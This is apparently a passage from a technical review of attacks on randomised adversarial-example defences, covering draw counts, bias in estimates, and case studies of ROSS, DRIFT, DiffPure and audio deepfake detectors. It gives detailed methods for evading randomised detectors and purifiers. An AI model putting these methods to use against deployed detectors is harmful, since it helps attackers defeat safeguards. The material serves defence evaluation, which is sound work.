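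Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that no method can improve on the order of ε⁻⁴ draws for every problem that meets Ghadimi and Lan's assumptions. They built a function whose relevant coordinates an optimiser has to discover one after another, and noise that reveals the next coordinate on only a fraction of about ε²/σ² of draws, so each discovery takes about σ²/ε² draws. *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (2026) shows that the order worsens to ε⁻⁶ if the variance can grow with the square of the distance from the start. The perturbation budget limits that distance for an attacker, so the worse rate should seldom matter to her.

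These bounds describe the hardest problems in a class, and an actual detector may be much easier to attack. They also concern the number of draws needed to reach a small gradient. The attacker may evade the detector long before that, and a point with a small gradient may be a poor local minimum. Networks with ReLU units also do not exactly meet the smoothness condition. The theory is therefore more useful for estimating how the number of draws grows than for estimating how many a given attack needs.

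Hardware can also favour larger batches. Gao and colleagues note in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that an attacker with enough memory can process all m draws in parallel, so running time depends only on k. They do not determine the best split between k and m, but say real white-box attackers have good reason to make both large.

The bound also applies to the average over runs, so a single run can do worse. By Markov's inequality, a run has at most a one-in-two chance of exceeding twice the average. Ghadimi and Lan therefore suggest making several independent runs from the same starting point, then using new draws to estimate the gradient at each result and choosing the result with the shortest estimated gradient. The probability that all of six runs exceed twice the average is at most 1/64. Choosing among them adds some risk, which shrinks as the number of new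 draws grows.

### Two biases

Estimates from few draws can also be wrong on average. One such bias arises when the attacker or the detector applies a curved function to an empirical mean. The dropout score U(x), for example, subtracts the squared length of the average output from the average squared length. Let V be the true variance of the outputs and μ their true mean. With L masks, the average squared length has an expected value of ‖μ‖² + V, while the squared length of the average has an expected value of ‖μ‖² + V/L, because the average itself varies. The difference is

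E( U(x) ) = (1 − 1/L) V.

On average, U(x) is about 3% below the true variance with 30 masks and 20% below it with five. With one mask, it is always zero. This bias matters if the attacker and the detector use different numbers of masks. Suppose the attacker uses five masks and lowers U(x) to an average of 0.02. The true variance is then 0.025, and a detector with 30 masks will compute a score of about 0.024, which is above its threshold of 0.02. The attacker can correct for the bias by multiplying her estimate by L/(L − 1), where L is the number of masks she uses.

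For a smooth function ℓ of a mean, the bias is roughly ½ℓ″(μ)σ²/m, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/m, faster than the random error. For example, suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9 on half the draws and 0.1 on the other half. The true average is 0.5, and its negative log is 0.69. The estimate averages 1.20 with one draw and about 0.73 with ten. An attacker can avoid this bias by using a linear loss, such as the difference between two fixed logits.

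The other bias comes from optimising on a fixed set of draws. Let L̂(x) be the average loss of a picture x on the fixed draws, and x̂ the picture that minimises it. For any picture x chosen in advance, min L̂ ≤ L̂(x), and taking expectations gives E(min L̂) ≤ L(x). Since this holds for the best x of all,

E( min L̂ ) ≤ min L ≤ E( L(x̂) ).

On average, the minimum score on the fixed draws is lower than any expected score the attacker could achieve, and the true expected score of her picture x is no better than the optimum. In the detector with two settings, the lowest possible expected score is 1. With K fixed draws, the minimised average score has an expected value of 1 − 1/K, while the true expected score of x averages 1 + 1/K. For five draws, these are 0.8 and 1.2.

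Enough fixed draws bring the two together, but the general guarantee asks for a lot of them. Suppose colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and each may change by up to 8. There are then at most 17^3072 possible pictures of CIFAR-10 size. If L̂ is within 0.05 of L for all of them, the true loss of x̂ is within 0.1 of the best possible. Dividing a 5% chance of error among all the pictures, as before, requires

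m = ln( 2 × 17^3072 / 0.05 ) / 0.005,

or about 1.74 million draws. Because of the logarithm, this number grows in proportion to the number of colour values, not the number of pictures. The calculation allows for any loss at all between 0 and 1, even one that changes wildly between neighbouring pictures, so a real attack may need far fewer draws.

### Getting more from each draw

An attacker can reduce the error without adding draws by choosing them in antithetic pairs. If the detector adds Gaussian noise, z and −z are equally likely, so she can average the gradients for both. The average has a variance of σ²(1 + ρ)/2, where σ² is the variance of the gradient from a single draw and ρ is the correlation between the two gradients. The error disappears if the gradient is linear in the noise (ρ = −1), but the second draw does not reduce the error if the gradient is the same for z and −z (ρ =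 1).

In the detector with two settings, one pair (θ = +1 and θ = −1) gives the exact average gradient, 2x. The speech detector compares transcripts of an opening portion that covers between 20% and 80% of the recording, so an attacker could pair 30% with 70%. Swapping the units that dropout keeps with those it drops works only at a dropout rate of one half, because at any other rate the swapped mask has a different distribution.

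Shared draws, already recommended for estimating gradients from score differences, also help an attacker tell which of two pictures is better. In the detector with two settings, the expected scores at x = 0.5 and x = 0.4 differ by 0.09. The measured difference has a variance of 0.04 with a shared draw and 1.64 with separate draws, so the attacker would need 41 times as many separate draws for the same accuracy.

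Some optimisers apply this idea to the gradient. They estimate the gradient accurately once, then update that estimate at each step by adding the change in a few sampled gradients between the previous picture and the current one, using the same draws for both. The pictures are close together, so the changes and their noise are small. Arjevani and colleagues describe two such methods, SPIDER and SNVRG, which reduce the total number of draws from order ε⁻⁴ to order ε⁻³. They prove that this is the best possible order under their assumptions. The methods require the gradient for a single draw to change smoothly, on average, as the picture changes. A kink in a ReLU network can violate this condition.

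Momentum reuses old gradients instead. The attacker keeps a running average in which each gradient counts, say, 0.9 times as much as the next one. If the gradients had the same mean and independent errors, the average would have 1/19 of the variance of a single gradient, for almost no extra computation. But the older gradients come from earlier versions of the picture, so they may point in an outdated direction. For sign-based steps, *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* reports that earlier work with momentum reached the usual rate, corresponding to ε⁻⁴, under standard assumptions.

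For some kinds of noise, the attacker can calculate an approximate average loss instead of sampling. In *May the Noise be with you*, Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) did this for a classifier with Gaussian noise in its first layer. They treated the outputs of each layer as independent Gaussian variables, passed their means and variances through the network, and differentiated a formula for the loss. On MNIST, at a noise strength of 0.6, a single step along this gradient left the noisy classifier almost as vulnerable as an unprotected one. Their gradient has no sampling error, but the Gaussian approximation introduces an error that more computation would not remove.

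### An attack on random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues combined several of these ideas. After finding that BaRT was weaker than its designers had reported, they built a stronger defence of the same kind, using only differentiable transformations from a pool of 33 and tuning the settings to maximise robustness. They tested it on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with a budget of 16/255, and on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

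| Attack | Accuracy on Imagenette | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| Ordinary EOT with a cross-entropy loss | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Their attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

Their attack averages the logits over draws and then raises the largest wrong logit relative to the correct one. It also halves the gradient through the network's main blocks, which gives more weight to the connections that skip those blocks. They borrowed this technique from attacks designed to transfer between networks, reasoning that each draw of the transformations acts like a new network. The attack uses an optimiser called AggMo, which combines several momentum terms with different decay rates so that the attacker does not have to find the best one.

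On Imagenette, AggMo without the new loss reduced accuracy to 23%. The new loss and the change to the gradient, without momentum, reduced it only to 51%. Momentum therefore seems to have contributed the most, as one would expect if noisy gradients were the main obstacle.

They measured the noise by computing the variance of each gradient sign across separate draws, then averaging over all colour values. A sign is +1 or −1, so its variance is 1 minus the square of its mean. A variance of 1 means positive and negative signs are equally common, and 0 means all draws agree. Across the losses and gradient changes they tried, attacks with lower variance reduced accuracy more. Ordinary EOT had the highest variance. This supports their explanation, although the comparison covers only a handful of attacks, and the losses also set different objectives for the optimiser.

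One of the changes fits the theory less well. Each draw of the defence normally has its own random choice and order of transformations. When all the draws within a step shared one choice and order, and only the other settings varied, the variance fell from 0.97 to 0.94, and accuracy under ordinary EOT fell from 70.8% to 51.4%. If all colour values behaved alike, about 59% of draws would have the more common sign at a variance of 0.97, and about 62% at 0.94.

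But draws that share an order agree partly because they share the same error. Let v be the part of a gradient's variance that comes from the order, and w the rest. The average over m draws has a variance of (v + w)/m with separate orders and a larger variance, v + w/m, with a shared order. Convergence theory therefore predicts that sharing weakens the attack, and the measured agreement between draws doesn't explain why the attack improved.

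Sitawarin and colleagues also tried AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for classifiers without randomness. With ten draws per gradient, it produced a wrong label at some point for 22.7% of the Imagenette pictures. When they classified the attacked pictures again with new draws, only 14.5% were misclassified, compared with 11.0% without any attack. AutoAttack usually stops attacking a picture after the first wrong label, so many of its apparent successes came from lucky draws.

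Two other measures of spread gave similar results: the cosine between each draw's gradient and the average gradient, and the share of components on which their signs agree. Both measures overstate agreement when there are few draws, because each gradient is part of the average it is compared with. With ten draws of pure noise, the cosine would still be about 0.32. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the averages of two separate sets of draws, which for pure noise have a cosine near zero.

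## How many draws have attacks needed in practice?

Most successful attacks on randomised defences have averaged over 1 to 40 draws of the noise per step and computed a few hundred to a few thousand gradients per input. The number of draws needed depends more on how much the gradient changes between noise settings than on how many settings there are. An attack that used three settings beat a detector with a continuous range of them, while an attack on a defence with four settings was still improving at 20 draws per step.

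### Noise with few settings

The only random quantity in the speech detector that compares transcripts of a recording's opening and of the whole recording is the length of the opening. Tramèr and colleagues fixed this length at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording rather than sampling it, and made the attack succeed at all three lengths at once. Each step therefore needed gradients for three openings and the full recording. All the finished recordings produced the attacker's chosen transcript and got past the detector, even when the length of the opening fell between the fixed values.

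Evading the detector took little extra distortion. The largest change to any waveform sample had a median of 46 on a scale with 65,536 values, compared with 41 for an attack on the speech recogniser alone.

The detector's designers had tried a very similar attack, which sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in that attack, because an attacker with no limit can simply drown out the recording, but they had no code to check. The most important change in their own attack was the target transcript for the opening of the recording. Suppose the chosen phrase is "open the front door" and the opening is currently transcribed as eight characters. Their attack pushes the opening's transcript towards "open the", the first eight characters of the phrase. If it instead used the first eight characters of the full recording's current transcript, the two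 parts of the loss would conflict, because that transcript changes during the attack.

Random rotation also uses a single random number. Gao and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, attacked a classifier that rotates each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. Attacks with 10 steps of 5 draws and 50 steps of 1 draw, each using 50 gradient computations in total, did equally well. Both fooled the classifier on every picture and produced a chosen label on 99.0% of them.

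The defence in *DRIFT* picks one of four small filters at random and applies it before the classifier. Its designers trained the filters so that their gradients would point in different directions, so pictures made against one filter seldom fooled the others. On one network, with a budget of 4/255, accuracy on the other filters stayed between 71% and 77%, compared with 80.5% on clean pictures. The designers also attacked the whole defence on this network with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step, which left the following accuracy.

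| Budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

The main tests in *DRIFT* used only 5 draws, although accuracy was still falling at 20, especially at the larger budgets. For a budget of 4/255, the paper highlights an accuracy of 64.2% under BPDA with EOT. The filters are differentiable, so an attacker does not need BPDA, and exact gradients lowered accuracy to 56.7%. Using 20 draws lowered it to 38.6%. The designers used 128 draws to plot the loss around a picture, so they could have averaged over many more than 5 in the main tests.

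Random sampling is also an inefficient way to average over four filters. Five draws include all four only 23% of the time, so most steps left out at least one filter. If the choice of filter is the only randomness, an attacker can get the exact average by computing one gradient per filter, which is fewer gradients than any of the three attacks used.

Using five random draws may have been no better than attacking one filter. An attack that always fools the filter it targets and leaves accuracy on the other three at about 74% would reduce average accuracy to about 56%, compared with 57.6% for the attack with five draws. Using the exact average over the filters would remove the sampling error, but minimising that average might still lead to a poor compromise between them, as happened with randomised ensembles.

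### One draw per step against older defences

Gao and colleagues also asked whether earlier attacks had needed averaging. They reran five published attacks with one draw per step, changing only the number of steps and the step size. In the table, k is the number of steps and m the number of draws per step.

| Defence | Original k × m | Success | New k × m | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops, with a vote over 30 | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 × 1 | 99.0% |
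| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 × 1 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 × 1 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all network | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 × 1 | 98.4% |
| Log-odds detector of Roth and colleagues | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 × 1 | 96.1% |

For the first three defences, one draw per step was enough, and the new attacks used between 10 and 150 times fewer gradients than the original attacks. Against the random-crop defence, each step used a single crop, 90 pixels wide, even though the defence voted over 30 crops. The original attackers wanted to break these defences and had not tried to minimise the computation needed.

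The k-winners-take-all network is deterministic. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its predictions jump when the input changes slightly. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by adding their own noise to the picture and averaging. According to the appendix to Gao and colleagues' paper, the attack raised the number of draws from 100 to 1,000 at step 20 and to 20,000 at step 40. The table lists the middle value, 1,000. On this schedule, 100 steps would take about 1.2 million gradients, compared with the 40,000 used in the rerun.

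The only detector in the table is the log-odds detector, which compares a picture's logits with and without noise. Both attacks on it used 4,000 gradients and the logit-matching loss. Averaging 40 draws per step succeeded every time, while using a single draw per step failed on 3.9% of pictures. The *Appendix* adds that the team did not tune the step size further, so a better choice might have closed this small gap. The *Appendix* also gives the dataset as ImageNet, while Tramèr and colleagues say the original attack was on CIFAR-10.

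### How small steps average the noise

An attack can average over the detector's noise without taking several draws per step. Suppose one colour value should rise, and the derivative of the loss with respect to it has a mean one tenth of its standard deviation, so a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. The attack's budget is 8/255, so clipping keeps the colour within 8/255 of its original value.

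With steps of 1/255, the value soon moves up and down within the budget, averaging only 3.4/255 above where it started. With steps of 0.1/255, it is mostly near the upper edge, averaging 7.4/255 above the start. Reaching the edge takes 80 net steps at this size, so a short run of wrong signs sets the value back only slightly. But every 100 steps produce a net gain of only about 8 steps, so the value needs roughly 1,000 steps to reach the edge.

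Averaging ten draws raises the share of correct signs to 62%. With a step size of 1/255, the value then reaches an average of 6.5/255 after about 26 steps, or 260 gradients. A single-draw attack with a step size of 0.25/255 reaches the same average after about 330 gradients. The two methods therefore take similar amounts of computation if the attacker chooses a suitable step size for each.

The *Appendix* reports the same pattern in a real attack. On the k-winners-take-all network, an attack with averaging lowered accuracy much faster per step than one without. When Gao and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of gradients instead, the two curves almost coincided, as long as the attack without averaging used smaller steps. They suggest that only averaged gradients are reliable enough for large steps.

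With implicit averaging, stronger noise forces the attacker to take smaller steps and more of them. If the mean derivative is one hundredth of its standard deviation, the single-draw attack needs roughly 34,000 steps of about 0.024/255 to reach 6.5/255. An attack with ten draws per step still needs about 33,000 gradients in total.

Small steps also fail if most draws give the wrong sign and a few large gradients outweigh them in the average, as in the earlier example.

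### Strong Gaussian noise

Gao and colleagues found the clearest advantage for averaging in a test with strong noise. The defence made 500 copies of an ImageNet picture, added Gaussian noise to each, and took a majority vote of the labels from a classifier trained on such noisy copies. The attacker had to make the defence output a specific wrong label, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Gao and colleagues first tested a weaker defence that adds noise of a randomly chosen type. Attacks with 10 steps of 10 draws and with 100 steps of 1 draw both succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Against Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, attacks using one draw per step still did well if they ran for more steps. At σ = 0.5, about 16 times the perturbation budget, averaging over draws clearly helped. With 1,000 gradients in total, 100 steps of 10 draws succeeded on 40.3% of pictures,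 compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of 1 draw.

The test used 1,000 pictures, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 5.5 percentage points. The step sizes may explain part of it. The *Appendix* lists the four step sizes the team tried for each attack, from 0.5/255 to 4/255. The smallest is five times the step size that worked with single draws against the log-odds detector. In the colour-value example, steps of 0.5/255 hold the single-draw attack to an average of 5.2/255 however long it runs. A smaller or shrinking step might therefore have narrowed the gap.

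Both attacks stopped at 1,000 gradients, so neither figure shows how robust the defence is. Gao and colleagues note that attacks aiming for a particular label are more likely to benefit from averaging, because they need more accurate gradients than attacks that accept any wrong label.

### Defences that random masks and mixtures protected

Averaging helped more against ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. A 200-step attack with one random mask per step left accuracy at 35%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 masks per step and reduced it to 15%. A version with adversarial training fell from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone. They suggest that the designers had trained this version on weak adversarial examples, because the attacks used in training did not average over masks.

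The attack with 40 masks used 8,000 gradients, compared with 200 for the other. Gao and colleagues did not try 8,000 smaller steps with a single draw each, so it is unclear whether that would have worked as well.

Another defence mixes the input with other pictures, in proportions of 60% to 40%, and averages the logits over 15 such mixtures. Its designers attacked it by making several adversarial pictures separately and averaging them, which left accuracy at about 57%. This attack was weak because each picture had been made by following unreliable gradients throughout. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of 15 mixtures at every step. After 50 steps, or 750 gradients, accuracy was 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

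An attacker can also use more draws than the defence does. The generative classifier that creates 10 random codes per class gave unstable answers, so Tramèr and colleagues used 100 codes while attacking it. The resulting pictures reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% when it used 10 codes again.

### Draws that take seconds

Computing a gradient takes a fraction of a second for most of these defences, but much longer for diffusion-based purification. This defence adds random noise to a picture and then runs a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small stages, to try to remove the adversarial change too. Each stage usually adds more randomness, and an exact gradient has to pass back through every stage.

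Let g be the time for one gradient, N the number of inputs in the test, and b the number of draws that the hardware can process at once without slowing down. An attack with k steps and m draws per step then takes about

T = N k m g / b.

*DRIFT* reports that DiffPure, a well-known purification defence, took 5.52 seconds to purify and classify one ImageNet picture at the lightest of three settings and 17.07 seconds at the strongest. Computing a gradient typically takes about three times as long as a forward pass. The table uses this ratio to estimate how long an attack would take with 100 steps, 20 draws per step and no parallel processing.

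| What the attacker differentiates | One gradient | One picture | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector that compares scores before and after light purification | 17 seconds | 9.2 hours | 1.0 years |
| Strong purification before classification | 51 seconds | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| Both | 68 seconds | 38 hours | 4.3 years |

More processors shorten the wait but do not reduce the total computation. Memory is also an obstacle. The *Appendix* reports that attacking a batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, and that a single ImageNet image did not fit. Gao and colleagues therefore did not complete an evaluation of DiffPure.

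They still criticised the designers' own test, which used 100 steps and 20 to 30 draws, as potentially inadequate because simpler defences had needed far more. Their reruns do not fully support this, because 200 to 1,000 gradients per picture had been enough for three of the five older defences, and the designers' test computed 2,000 to 3,000. They also objected that the designers had not looked for adversarial pictures that the diffusion model would treat as natural and leave largely unchanged. This objection does not depend on the number of draws.

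*DRIFT* reports its own tests of DiffPure with a budget of 4/255 and 40 steps. On one network, accuracy was 65.4% when the attacker ignored the purification and 36.4% when she averaged gradients over it. On another, the figures were 61.6% and 37.6%. The paper describes the combined BPDA and EOT attack as using five draws per step, which would make 200 gradients per picture.

AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks, left accuracy at 40.9% on the first network and 43.2% on the second, both higher than under PGD. AutoAttack normally does at least as well as plain PGD on a fixed network, so this suggests the randomness weakened it. More draws might have lowered accuracy further.

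*DRIFT* gives no result for BPDA with EOT on DiffPure, because backpropagating through the diffusion model took too much memory. Using the identity function as BPDA's stand-in would avoid that backpropagation. Each draw would then take little longer than a forward pass, so 200 draws would take about an hour per picture at the strongest setting. The gradients would be less accurate, and more draws would not correct the error.

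### A gate in front of the purifier

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kayhan and Yan, 2026) uses diffusion to protect a synthetic speech detector, both by detecting adversarial inputs and by cleaning them. The attacker tries to change a fake recording slightly so that the speech detector accepts it as genuine.

The system first purifies each recording lightly and compares the detector's scores before and after. If the score changes by more than a threshold, the system purifies the recording more strongly before making its final decision. Otherwise it passes the original recording to the detector. The designers set the threshold using recordings without adversarial changes.

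This lets the attacker get past the system with less computation. If her recording gets a high score that light purification barely changes, the strong purification never runs, and she does not need gradients for it. With DiffPure's timings as a rough guide, that would cut the attack from 38 hours per input to about 9. Audio timings will differ, and longer recordings will take more time because the system splits them into windows and purifies each one separately.

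Kayhan and Yan tested three white-box attack settings on three speech detectors, and report that the system also remained effective against an attacker who knew about it. The system's check resembles the log-odds detector, so an informative test would use an attack that matches the scores of genuine speech, with and without purification, instead of one that pushes for the highest score. The test would also need to measure how the result changes with the number of draws.

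### Recent detectors that combine noisy copies

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes ROSS, a detector of pictures unlike those in the training data. ROSS makes 25 copies of a picture, each with Gaussian noise added, and scores each copy with an existing detector. It then combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary, and treats a picture as like the training data if its scores are high and stable.

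Their main tests ran 40 steps of PGD on the existing detector's score, without noise. They also tried EOT on ROSS itself, with N = 5 and a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. This attack was weaker than plain PGD, leaving the AUC about 3 points higher and the share of unfamiliar pictures that ROSS wrongly accepted about 7 points lower.

Stoica and colleagues explain this with Gao and colleagues' finding that averaging helps only when the noise is strong. But the plain PGD in that earlier work attacked the noisy defence, with one draw per step, so the finding does not show that attacking the noise-free score is the best option available.

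An attack that takes the defence into account should normally do better than one that ignores it. Tramèr and colleagues treat the opposite result as a sign that the adaptive attack is badly designed. One possible cause here is that ROSS takes the median score over the noisy copies. The median's gradient passes only through the middle copy, so an attacker who backpropagates through ROSS's own score gets almost no averaging, even with many copies. The attacker could instead raise the mean score, which uses the gradients of all the copies.

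More copies would not have taken much longer. On a single graphics card, Stoica and colleagues measured 9.6 milliseconds per picture for the simplest existing detector and 11.4 for ROSS with 25 copies. The difference is small because the card processes the copies in parallel. An attack with 25 or 100 draws per step seems feasible, and would be a better test than one with 5.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) uses random shifts to protect a detector of manufacturing defects. The detector has only a few pictures of normal products. It divides each new picture into patches and measures how far each patch's features are from those of the nearest normal patch. The defence repeats this for several slightly shifted versions of the picture and takes the median distance at each position. It also includes a small network meant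 to restore the features of altered pictures.

The first version is always unshifted, and the others are shifted by a random whole number of pixels in each direction. The network that computes the features uses patches 14 pixels wide. If the shifts are smaller than one patch, there are at most 14 × 14 = 196 possible shifts. An attacker could compute the exact average over all the shifts, and 20 steps would take 3,920 gradients, about as many as the attacks on the log-odds detector used.

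The nearest normal patch can change abruptly as the picture changes, which makes exact gradients unreliable, so Khan and Krawczyk trained a small network to predict the distances and used its gradients for their attacks. They report that the defence raised the AUC under attack by about 27% and withstood an adaptive attack. More draws would reduce the error from random shifts but not any error in the predicted distances, so a strong test would need to vary both the number of draws and the predicting network.

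### When each draw costs a query

An attacker who can only query a remote system needs a new query for every draw, and the system may limit her queries or notice them. Because she cannot control the noise, even comparing two pictures takes repeated queries. To pick the better of two pictures 95% of the time, she needs about 6 queries for each if their average scores differ by one standard deviation of the noise, and 541 for each if they differ by a tenth of that. With 10,000 queries, she can make 833 comparisons in the first case but only 9 in the second.

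The *Random Logit Scaling* tests used ten repeats per picture, which is enough to detect large differences in score but not small ones. The attack still usually succeeded against three earlier defences, so it must often have found changes with large effects on the score.

Gao and colleagues agree that random preprocessing makes attacks harder when the attacker has few queries. They add that the attacker may be able to work out which preprocessing the system uses and then average over it on her own computer, where draws use no queries. This is harder if the system keeps changing the kind of randomness it uses.

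### When to stop adding draws

The usual test is to keep raising m, the number of draws, until the attack stops improving. An evaluator can double m, choose a new step size, and measure success again on fresh noise. With 1,000 pictures and a success rate near 50%, the rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a smaller improvement may be due to chance.

The results in *DRIFT* show why the evaluator should repeat this at each budget. Going from 10 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 1.1 points at a budget of 1/255 but by 6.3 points at 8/255. At 8/255, going from 5 to 10 draws had lowered it by 12.7 points, about twice as much. If each further doubling lowered accuracy by half as much as the one before, accuracy would level off at about 12%, well below the 18.5% measured with 20 draws. Three measurements are too few to make this estimate reliable, but they show that 20 draws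 were not enough at 8/255.

Doubling m also doubles the computation, so the evaluator should separately try doubling the number of steps. If that helps just as much, the attack needed more gradients in total rather than more draws per step. If neither helps, the attack may have reached its limit or may be using the wrong loss, as happened when attacks on the log-odds detector averaged the classification loss.

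Attacking the network with its random component removed can help tell these cases apart. After reducing ME-Net's accuracy to 15%, Tramèr and colleagues attacked its classifier without the random masks and could not get the accuracy below 10%. The classifier was fairly robust on its own, so they concluded that a better attack on the full defence was unlikely to lower its accuracy much further.

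## How is an attack's reliability measured?

A randomised detector flags an altered picture x′ with some probability P(x′), which an evaluator can only estimate by running the detector on many random draws of its noise and counting the flags. The estimate is unbiased if those draws had no influence on how the picture was made or chosen. Draws that were used to guide the attack, or to choose among its results, tend to make the picture look harder to detect than it is.

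An evaluation involves three sample sizes. The attacker averages over m draws at each step, and the detector combines L draws into each verdict. The evaluator then needs n verdicts on the finished picture, which take n × L draws that the attack did not use. Much of the evidence on choosing n and L comes from randomised classifiers, where the evaluator counts wrong labels instead of failures to flag the picture.

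### Why the best candidate looks too good

An attack with 100 steps produces 100 candidate pictures, and it is tempting to keep whichever one the detector flagged least. Suppose the candidates are all equally good, and the detector flags each of them half the time. If F(j) is the probability that a candidate gets j flags or fewer, the lowest count among the 100 averages

(1 − F(0))^100 + (1 − F(1))^100 + (1 − F(2))^100 + …

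With 10 verdicts per candidate, this comes to 1.25 flags, or 12.5%.

| Verdicts per candidate | Average detection rate measured for the best of 100 | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 100 | about 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 46% | 50% |

The bias is larger still if the attack stops at its first success. If the detector flags every candidate 95% of the time and the attack checks each one once, 99.4% of runs will record a success within 100 steps, but the saved picture will pass only 5% of the time. The minimum on a fixed set of draws is optimistic for the same reason. The remedy in both cases is to choose one picture and then measure it on new draws.

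AutoAttack's version for randomised defences had this fault. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), the code accepted a picture as adversarial after a single wrong label, so it could keep one that had fooled the classifier by chance over one that would fool it more often. A corrected version classifies each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. This lowered the measured accuracy of purification defences by up to 10 percentage points. Accepting lucky successes can therefore make an attack look stronger while it runs, even though its pictures do worse when rechecked. A picture's final score should also come from new draws, not the 20 used to select it.

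Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, rechecked an attack called DiffAttack. Its designers had reported that it reduced the accuracy of the purification defence DiffPure to 46.88%. Du and colleagues ran the attack's code, saved the altered pictures and classified them again with new noise. Accuracy was 55.49% with one noise draw per classification and 61.57% with 50. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests probably used different photographs, and classifying with 50 draws is a stronger defence than classifying with one.

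### Draws for the attack and draws for the verdict

When Hill and colleagues tested their energy-based defence, which cleans a picture in 1,500 small noisy steps, they set the number of draws used by the attack separately from the number used to judge whether it had succeeded. Earlier evaluations had usually judged success on one draw, or on the 10 to 30 draws that the attack used, and Hill and colleagues called this unsound.

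Their own attack used 15 draws at each step, both to estimate the gradient and to get a provisional label. If that label was wrong, they classified the picture again with 150 draws, and counted a success only if the label was still wrong. They found that the attack gained little from more than 20 to 30 draws, far fewer than the 150 or so needed for a stable verdict.

A verdict on a borderline picture can need more draws than a gradient does. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.2 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between draws. A verdict based on one draw is wrong 42% of the time. Averaging 10 draws reduces this to 26%, and averaging 150 to 0.7%. The attacker can tolerate errors of this size in her gradient because they partly cancel over many steps, but nothing later corrects a wrong verdict.

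Rechecking with 150 draws reduces the selection effect but does not remove it. If a 150-draw verdict is wrong 1% of the time and the attack triggers 300 rechecks, there is a 95% chance that at least one will wrongly count as a success. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that some successes late in long attacks were probably due to leftover randomness. Another 150 draws on the saved picture would identify most of these.

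Du and colleagues measured how much the number of draws per verdict affects a result by testing DiffPure three times on the same 60 photographs, with 20 draws per attack step. With one draw per verdict, accuracy under attack was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% (standard deviation 5.4 points). With 50 draws per verdict, it was 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% (standard deviation 1.7 points). Three trials give only a rough estimate of the spread, and each photograph accounts for 1.7 points of accuracy, but a single trial with one draw per verdict could clearly have misled them.

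A stable measurement can still come from a weak attack. Hill and colleagues reported 54.9% accuracy for their defence against an attack that used BPDA, which skipped the cleaning steps when it computed gradients. Du and colleagues, who include Hill, computed exact gradients by storing each intermediate picture and recomputing one cleaning step at a time. They tested a version of the defence with smooth activation functions, using 50 draws per verdict. Its accuracy was 49.8% against BPDA and 6.1% against the attack with exact gradients.

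### How many fresh verdicts to collect

If the detector flags a picture with probability p, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent verdicts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. No flags in 100 verdicts means that p is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1%, an evaluator needs 299 verdicts with no flags.

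The detector's false positive rate is a natural target for the bound. If that rate is 5%, 59 verdicts with no flags are enough. If it is 1%, the evaluator needs 299 verdicts with no flags, 473 with one, or 628 with two. She should fix the number of verdicts in advance, because if she keeps adding them until the bound looks good, she is again selecting a lucky result.

When the detector flags a picture at least once, an exact interval shows how uncertain the estimated flag rate is. Suppose it flags a picture 3 times in 300, which gives an estimate of 1%. The lower end of the 95% interval is the flag probability at which 3 or more flags would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the probability at which 3 or fewer would. Here the interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%.

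These bounds apply to one picture. To claim that P is below 1% for each of 1,000 pictures, with 95% confidence in all the claims together, the evaluator needs 986 verdicts per picture, all without a flag. *DRIFT* measured 17 seconds for one pass through DiffPure at its strongest setting, so even 299 verdicts of one draw each would take 85 minutes per picture without parallel processing.

An average over a test set needs far fewer verdicts per picture. With N randomly chosen pictures and n verdicts on each, the variance of the measured average is

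( Var(P) + E( P(1 − P) ) / n ) / N,

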